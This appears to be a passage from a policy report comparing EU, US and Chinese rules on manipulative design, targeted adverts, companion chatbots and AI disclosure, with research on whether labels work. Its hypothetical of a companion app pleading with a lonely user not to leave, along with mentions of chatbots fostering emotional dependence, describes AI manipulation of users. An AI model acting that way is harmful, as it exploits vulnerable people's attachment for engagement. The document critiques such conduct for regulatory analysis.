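On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act*. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which the proposal's explanatory memorandum (European Commission, 2026) describes as older than "the data and attention economy". The proposal covers ordinary shops as well as websites, so Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call its title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

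An EU directive takes effect through the national laws of 27 member states, while a regulation such as the proposed Act applies directly. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that this is the main reason for the move from directives to a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. For infringements that affect much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities acting together across borders would be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

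If a company had a turnover of €10 billion worldwide, including €500 million in the countries where it broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. A national authority limited to 4% of turnover in those countries could fine it at most €20 million.

Two general changes matter most for emotional manipulation. The first is in Article 3(3), which states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision the law protects from unfair influence. A companion app could therefore break the law by keeping someone in a conversation, even if it never sold them anything. The Commission already reads the current directive this way, but the proposal would remove any doubt.

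Article 5(3) rewords the test of vulnerability. If a practice mainly affects vulnerable consumers, authorities can judge it by its likely effect on them rather than on the average consumer. The current directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", while the new text lists disability, age, credulity and any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

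The death of a spouse would surely qualify, so the proposal would protect grieving people whom the AI Act's exploitation ban leaves out. An isolated person who can barely get through the evening might also qualify, but someone who is often a little lonely probably would not. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can arise from personal circumstances. Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, is more critical of making vulnerability personal, and points out that the law has traditionally used the concept to "see" the people most in need of protection.

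### Deceptive designs

Article 10 would prohibit any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but only for online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover every trader with a website or app.

Ten designs would be illegal in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to prove that they caused harm. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the draft that leaked shortly before publication, they include:

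- asking users again and again to change a decision they have already made
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- sending fake notifications that someone has contacted the user
- making a service much harder to cancel than to join.

The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this, but want the Commission to have the same power over the list of banned practices outside the digital world.

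It is unclear how well Article 10 applies to chatbots. Lawmakers wrote it with buttons, menus and checkout pages in mind, but a chatbot can manipulate a user with an ordinary sentence. The Article covers how a trader "operates" an interface as well as how the trader designs it, and a regulator could argue that this includes what a chatbot writes. A court might instead apply the Act's general ban on unfair practices to the chatbot's words.

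### Adverts and prices based on a profile

Article 12 would stop traders from targeting adverts by profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data as defined in EU data protection law, such as data on health, religion or political opinions.

In its impact assessment, which compares policy options before a proposal, the Commission preferred an option that included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. That ban did not reach the final text. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12.

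The omission matters because data about many weaknesses are not legally sensitive. An advertiser who targets people diagnosed with depression uses health data, which are sensitive, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are sensitive too. But an advertiser who targets people in financial panic may use only the time of day and their interest in overdraft charges. Article 12 would not stop that advert, although the general ban on unfair practices might.

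Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm a consumer if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither Article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also allows a trader to benefit from not knowing that a consumer is vulnerable.

A company that charged more to everyone a detector flagged as distressed could cite the detector's errors to argue that it was never reasonably certain about any of them. A rule against targeting people *because* a system scores them as distressed would remove this defence, since the company's records would show how it had used the score, whether or not the score was right.

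### Addictive features and the off switch

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and "certain AI interactions". The leaked draft that Eastmoney described referred to AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep users interacting. Companies would mostly have to let adults switch such features off.

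This proposal and another on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, thinks an off switch leaves too much work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the right to refuse a nuisance to use and the public blamed the law. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

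This objection is especially strong for companion apps. Someone who is deeply attached to a companion may be very unlikely to look for a setting that makes it colder. About three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the default ranked feed, although they could have switched at any time. Some surely preferred it, but others had probably never considered the alternative.

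EDRi's other evidence is weaker. In the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted people to opt in to addictive features, but that figure covers only respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design. Requiring companions to be cold by default would also mean that people who use one for comfort have to ask for warmth, and some might find that embarrassing or give up.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category. Its head of European tech policy, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any absorbing book or television series.

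Grady is right that the evidence for addiction is thin, but under a consumer law, regulators can object to a fake notification because it tricks people, whether or not they are addicted. The complaint about books is harder to answer, because "excessive" has no obvious threshold. A rule that named specific tactics, such as trying to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, would avoid this problem.

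### Support, opposition and what happens next

*EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) called the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money. Before the proposal appeared, BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had put the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. Academics had asked for stronger rules, with DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calling for a ban on design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. Such a ban would go much further than making features easier to switch off, but it would be difficult to apply because nearly every commercial service serves its owner's interests to some degree.

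Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies argued in the consultation that no new law was necessary because existing EU law already addressed the harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that this has not stopped it from spreading. The disagreement is therefore mainly about enforcement. The best argument for the new law, even if its principles are old, is that a list of banned designs saves regulators from having to prove unfairness from scratch each time.

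The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year and cost businesses €678 million. The harm figure includes people's lost time, so it depends on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling.

The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. Germany's government had already objected in October, preferring to amend the existing directives. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants lawmakers to clarify how the rules relate to one another, so that a company cannot defend a manipulative feature by saying that users can turn it off.

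### Stronger rules for children

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, goes further but protects only minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 covers both companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to assess the risks before release and avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

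Roeingh sees two difficulties. First, a companion's individual messages may all look harmless. The companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and invites them to come back tomorrow, and only the repetition over months creates dependence. Second, warmth can come from training on users' approval, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

The proposal would also stop chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without that exception, a chatbot could miss a warning sign because it had no access to the suicidal thoughts a child described the day before. But the evidence for restricting memory is weak, since memory had little effect on attachment in the trials by Akbulut and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues. Those trials followed adults for a few weeks, so memory might still matter for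 children or over longer periods. Memory also gives a company more personal information to misuse, which is a separate reason to limit it.

### American laws on companion chatbots

New York's law has been in force since November 2025. It applies to AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

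California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

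An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Lawmakers removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law addresses two real dangers, misleading users into thinking they are talking to a person and failing to respond when a user is suicidal, but it does little to limit the tactics that keep people talking.

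Reminders are also a weak defence against emotional influence, which can work on people who already know they are talking to software. If a notice appeared at the start and then every three hours, most conversations would end before the second one.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to provide information about their companion chatbots, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters and measure harm, especially to children and teenagers. Such an inquiry gathers facts and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It can be slow. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media in December 2020 and published the results in September 2024.

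The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It would do little for adults beyond requiring regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. This could help adults too, but only after someone had been harmed and could prove the cause.

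### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would forbid companies from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They would also prohibit "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

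The draft would require services that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way to leave, and would forbid them from obstructing users who want to go. If a user asks to leave by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service would have to stop promptly.

Other parts of the draft are more troubling. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and intervene if they found extreme distress. This could save lives, but it means monitoring the moods of everyone who uses the service, and companies could also use that ability to exploit them. The draft also broadly bans content that threatens national security or social order, so the rules would strengthen political control as well as protect users.

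### A companion that pleads with a lonely adult

Suppose Paul is a healthy 45-year-old who lives alone and pays for a companion app. When he says goodnight, the app often tells him that it needs him and begs him to stay, and he usually does for a while. After six months he sleeps badly and sees less of his friends. The table applies each law as if Paul lived where that law applies.

| Law | Status | Would it reach the pleading? |
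|---|---|---|
| AI Act, exploitation ban | In force | Probably not, because loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | In force | Possibly, with proof of significant harm |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Possibly, as an aggressive practice |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 2026 | Probably, under several provisions |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | No, because Paul is an adult |
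| New York's companion law | In force | No, though he would get reminders that it is not human |
| California's SB 243 | In force | No |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | In force | Possibly, with proof of substantial injury |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | Yes, if the app obstructs his attempt to leave |

Under the AI Act's manipulation ban, a regulator could fairly easily show that pleading changes behaviour, but the extra half-minute or so that people stayed in the farewell experiment is hardly significant harm. The regulator would have to link months of pleading to Paul's poor sleep and lost friendships, and the company would reply that he was lonely before he installed the app. The FTC would face the same difficulty under American law, because it must show a substantial injury that Paul could not reasonably have avoided, and he could have closed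 the app.

The existing EU directive may be more useful than either. It already bans aggressive practices, including undue influence and the exploitation of a serious misfortune. The regulator would have to show that the chatbot's pleading was likely to make an average consumer, or an average member of a vulnerable group, take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but it would not have to prove significant harm to Paul. The main doubts are whether such pleading amounts to undue influence, and whether a court would treat staying in a conversation as a transactional decision.

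The Digital Fairness Act would settle the second doubt and add other ways to challenge the pleading. Repeated requests to reverse a decision would be illegal even without proof of harm, and pleas that follow every goodbye look much like such requests. The company could limit the app to one plea per evening, which might not count as repeated, but Article 10's general ban on manipulative interfaces could still apply. Under Article 17, Paul could probably turn the pleading off if he knew about the setting and wanted to use it. If the only switch removed the companion's whole personality, he would have to accept the manipulation or lose the companionship he pays for.

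China's draft would be the simplest to apply to Paul's case. An inspector could open a test account, say goodbye a few hundred times and count how often the app responded by trying to keep the user there. They would not need to know that Paul was lonely, what the company intended or how much sleep he had lost. Companies could meet such a standard while still offering companionship, as Flourish did in the farewell audit.

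## Limits on targeting and duties of transparency

Tailored persuasion is harder for an inspector to detect than a companion app's pleas to its users, which appear on the screen. Each person sees only their own version and has nothing to compare it with. The European Union has therefore limited the data advertisers can use and required companies to disclose how they choose what people see. These rules cover adverts and ranked feeds in some detail but barely apply to what a chatbot writes.

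### Adverts and feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest services since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Its text, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, places some duties on online platforms, which publish content from their users, and further duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

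| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Online platforms | Mark adverts, name who is behind them and explain why the user is seeing them; no targeting by profiles that use sensitive data |
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main criteria for ranking posts, and any ways to change them |
| 28 | Online platforms | No profile-based adverts for users they are reasonably certain are minors |
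| 34–35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and mental wellbeing, among others |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |
| 39 | Very large platforms and search engines | Keep a public archive of adverts until a year after they last appeared |
| 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

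Article 38 lets users choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but it does not make that feed the default, and a company can make choosing it tedious. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep such a feed once they had chosen it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. A feed without profiling also need not be chronological. A platform could rank posts by their popularity among all users, which might still favour hostile posts.

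The archive in Article 39 must include an advert's content, who paid for it, how many people it reached and which groups the advertiser meant to include or exclude. This works well when a party aims an advert at pensioners, but badly when a lender asks a platform to find people likely to apply for a loan. The lender has chosen no group, so the archive could list the advert as untargeted even if the software showed it mostly to people lying awake at night worrying about money.

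Researchers could look for such patterns under Article 40, but they must first show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data safe. The regulator in the country where the company is based then requests the data. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

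The Commission enforced these rules in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for keeping an inadequate advert archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Political adverts and the companies that stopped selling them

The EU has a stricter law for political adverts, most of which took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Osborne Clarke (2024). Under Article 18 of this regulation, the European Union allows campaigns to use personal data to target or deliver online political adverts only on three conditions:

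- Whoever controls the data collected them from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting does not involve profiling with sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions.

Cambridge Analytica's work would have failed all three, because the firm got its data from Kogan, most of the people in the data had not consented, and the firm scored them for partisanship.

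Each political advert must carry a label that names its sponsor and states whether it was targeted. A fuller notice gives the amount spent, whether the money came from outside the EU, which groups the campaign targeted, what kinds of data it used and whether AI helped to target or deliver the advert. The notice does not have to state whether AI wrote the advert. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years, and the regulation provides for a European archive of all online political adverts.

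However, the two biggest sellers of online adverts have left the EU market for political adverts. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025. Google objected that the law's definition of a political advert was too broad to apply reliably, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The definition includes adverts meant to influence legislation, so Meta's decision also affected charities. The encyclopaedia entry *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* mentions warnings that the law could discourage campaigning on subjects such as abortion and domestic violence.

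The withdrawal stopped paid political microtargeting on these services more thoroughly than the law required, at least officially. But politicians can still post for free, and the platform's ranking determines who sees their posts. That helps politicians who already have many followers, and it may reward those who write provocative posts. Transparency also declined. In September 2025 the Irish researcher Liz Carolan reported that Google appeared to have deleted its seven-year archive of political adverts in the EU.

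The withdrawal has probably changed few voters' opinions. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of removing political adverts from people's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout.

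But presidential candidates are already famous, while a newcomer in a local race may need adverts just to become known. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues found that a much wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television in 2018, especially in races for lower offices. Losing cheap online adverts could therefore protect incumbents. This is a good objection to the platforms' withdrawal from political advertising, but a weaker one to the law, which still allows newcomers to buy adverts that use no personal data. A narrower legal definition of political advertising might persuade platforms to sell it again.

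### What people must be told about AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains its main duties:

- Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.
- Providers of generative AI must add marks to its output that software can detect.
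- Organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label them.

Providers of systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so all these duties now apply. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

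Published AI-generated text needs no label if either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has had control over it, and a person or organisation is legally responsible for publishing it. A campaign could therefore have AI write a hundred versions of a leaflet and avoid the label by taking responsibility for them all and having a knowledgeable member of staff check the substance of each one, not just the spelling.

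The duty on emotion recognition is also narrower than it sounds, because the AI Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. A chatbot that inferred despair from a typed sentence would fall outside the definition. A company that sold a headset like Wei and colleagues', which adapted a chatbot's arguments to heart rate and pupil size, would have to tell people about the system but not its purpose.

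People learn that they are talking to a machine, but Article 50 does not require the company to tell them that the chatbot adapted its answer to them, or which facts about them it relied on.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

ChatGPT has come under the DSA's strictest rules. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a press release of 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine" and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. It is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

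The label limits what the DSA covers. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could send users to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but many conversations involve no web search. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a discussion of whom to vote for largely would not.

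Personalisation may matter most in that discussion. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended a Senate candidate to a Michigan Democrat when memory was on but not when it was off. In Europe, the DSA might not cover such an answer.

Article 34 requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of these. This seems a sensible reading, since a user can move from a search to a discussion of its results without leaving the conversation. The Commission has not yet settled the question.

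OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would bring adverts in ChatGPT to Europe. Because ChatGPT is classified as a search engine, OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of these adverts. But the DSA's ban on targeting adverts with sensitive data does not cover ChatGPT's search function, since Articles 26 to 28 apply only to online platforms. Data protection law would usually still require explicit consent for such targeting. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban beyond platforms, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

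The table compares what the DSA and the AI Act require for three kinds of content.

| | Advert on a very large platform | Ranked feed on a very large platform | Answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must be able to find out | Who paid, and the main reasons for showing it to them | The main ranking criteria | That it comes from AI |
| Version without profiling | Not required, but profiling with sensitive data is illegal | Required | Possibly required for search results |
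| Public archive | Required | Not required | Not required |

Nobody has to archive a chatbot's tailored answers, because they are neither adverts nor ranked feeds. Users can save their own conversations and ask the company for a copy of their personal data, but they cannot find out what answers the same chatbot gave other users.

Messages from a campaign's own chatbot may count as political advertising, but the regulation's labels and archive suit adverts that stay the same for everyone who sees them. A chatbot that talks to 10,000 voters has 10,000 different conversations, and publishing them would also expose what the voters said.

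### Whether disclosure protects people

The European Commission expects people to make better-informed decisions if they know when they are dealing with AI. Disclosure protects them from undue influence only if they notice it, believe it and then correct for the influence by about the right amount.

In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labelling a message as written by an AI or a human changes how persuasive it is. They had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

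Calling the AI an "expert" may have made the label reassuring, so a plainer label might have worked better. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues found a chatbot equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or posed as a human. People may be judging the argument on its quality, which does not depend on who wrote it. A label about authorship also does not help them tell which of a chatbot's 25 factual claims are wrong.

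Labelling content as AI-generated can make people distrust accurate information. In two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants rated headlines with this label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them.

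Warnings about targeting have not done much better. In a study reported in 2025, Fabio Carrella and colleagues showed people political adverts that did or did not match their personality, sometimes with a warning that the advert targeted them. People found the matched adverts more persuasive, and the adverts kept this advantage despite the warning. These ratings are weak evidence about changes of mind, but they give no support to the idea that a warning is enough.

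People can learn to recognise targeted adverts. In two experiments with 828 people, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had some participants fill in a short questionnaire about one of their own personality traits. Participants then judged which adverts targeted people like them. The questionnaire improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, while reading a description of the trait did not help. This is a large gain from a few minutes' work, but the task told people exactly what to look for. The experiments also did not test whether people could resist targeted adverts, which Carrella's result suggests is harder than spotting them.

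A label will achieve little if few people read it, even if it works on everyone who does. Suppose an advert moves opinion by 5 points, 30% of viewers notice the label, and noticing it halves the advert's effect. The average effect falls only to 4.25 points.

The best reason for hope is that people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions seemed to expect flattery from chatbots and discount it. A message such as "this answer draws on what you told me about your politics" might help users more than a notice that they are talking to AI, but none of these experiments tested such a specific disclosure.

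Disclosure can also work without changing how anyone responds to a message. An archive of targeted messages lets journalists discover that a candidate has promised farmers one thing and city residents another, and lets opponents answer claims they would otherwise never see. Experiments in which labels did not change people's responses are therefore not evidence against archives.

### Free speech

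American lawmakers would find it hard to copy the EU's limits on data, because the First Amendment protects speech and sometimes the use of data to target it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records to market drugs to them. Political messages usually get stronger protection than marketing, so a ban on using voter profiles would be even harder to defend in court.

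Disclosure rules are more likely than limits to survive a court challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending on political speech, but eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

Transparency duties also have limits. A Maryland law would have made a group of newspapers publish and keep records of the political adverts on their websites, but in 2019 a federal appeals court stopped the state from enforcing it against them. Google had already stopped accepting political adverts in Maryland because of the law, much as it later did in the EU. When a disclosure rule costs a company more than political adverts earn it, the company may drop the adverts, and people lose lawful speech as well as the information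 about who paid for it.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects ranked feeds and chatbots. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected expression, but left open whether this applies to software that responds only to users' behaviour. The law on chatbots is even less settled. At an early stage of the Garcia case, the judge declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. A duty to give "balanced" answers would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because the government would have to decide what counts as balanced. If companies instead published measurements of a chatbot's slant, readers could make that judgement themselves.

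### Defaults, data limits and audits

Consent rules rely on people making a careful choice each time a company asks, and most people soon tire of that. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues studied how more than 80,000 visitors to a German website responded to cookie notices. The design of the notice strongly affected what people chose, and the results suggested that fewer than 0.1% would allow third-party cookies if every option were off by default. When a company reports that most users agreed, the design of its notice may therefore explain the result more than users' preferences do.

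The political advertising regulation is meant to reduce this fatigue. If someone has already refused through an automatic setting, a company cannot normally ask again. It must also offer people who refuse an equivalent way to use the service without political adverts.

Protective defaults also work for people who never read a notice. A chatbot could answer political questions without using its memory of the user unless the user asked it to. Some people would then miss personalisation they would have liked, such as an answer about how a party's tax plan affects someone with their income. They could switch it on, but if it were on by default, people who didn't know it existed would be unlikely to switch it off.

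Limits on data also work whether or not the user notices them, and they reduce what a company can leak or misuse. But they would make AI only slightly less persuasive, because the chatbots tested by Hackenburg and colleagues were nearly as persuasive without personal data. Privacy and the protection of people in vulnerable moments are stronger reasons to limit data than making political chatbots less convincing.

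Independent audits can examine what a system does, including anything its designers didn't intend. The DSA requires very large services to have one every year. The auditor cannot take a fee that depends on the result, or have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year. But the company still pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year, so audits by researchers with no such interest are a useful check.

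The main drawback of outside audits of chatbots is the risk to privacy. An expert quoted by Tech Policy Press before the designation warned that transparency rules could raise particular privacy concerns for these services. A full archive of conversations would be dangerous because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and state of mind.

The Princeton audit avoided most of this problem by using prepared questions. Regulators could do the same with accounts that have invented profiles. This method misses effects that depend on people's own wording, but investigators could compare what a chatbot tells a frightened borrower and a calm one without reading a real person's conversations. The DSA also lets regulators require OpenAI to explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tested them, so they could check the company's explanation against their own results.
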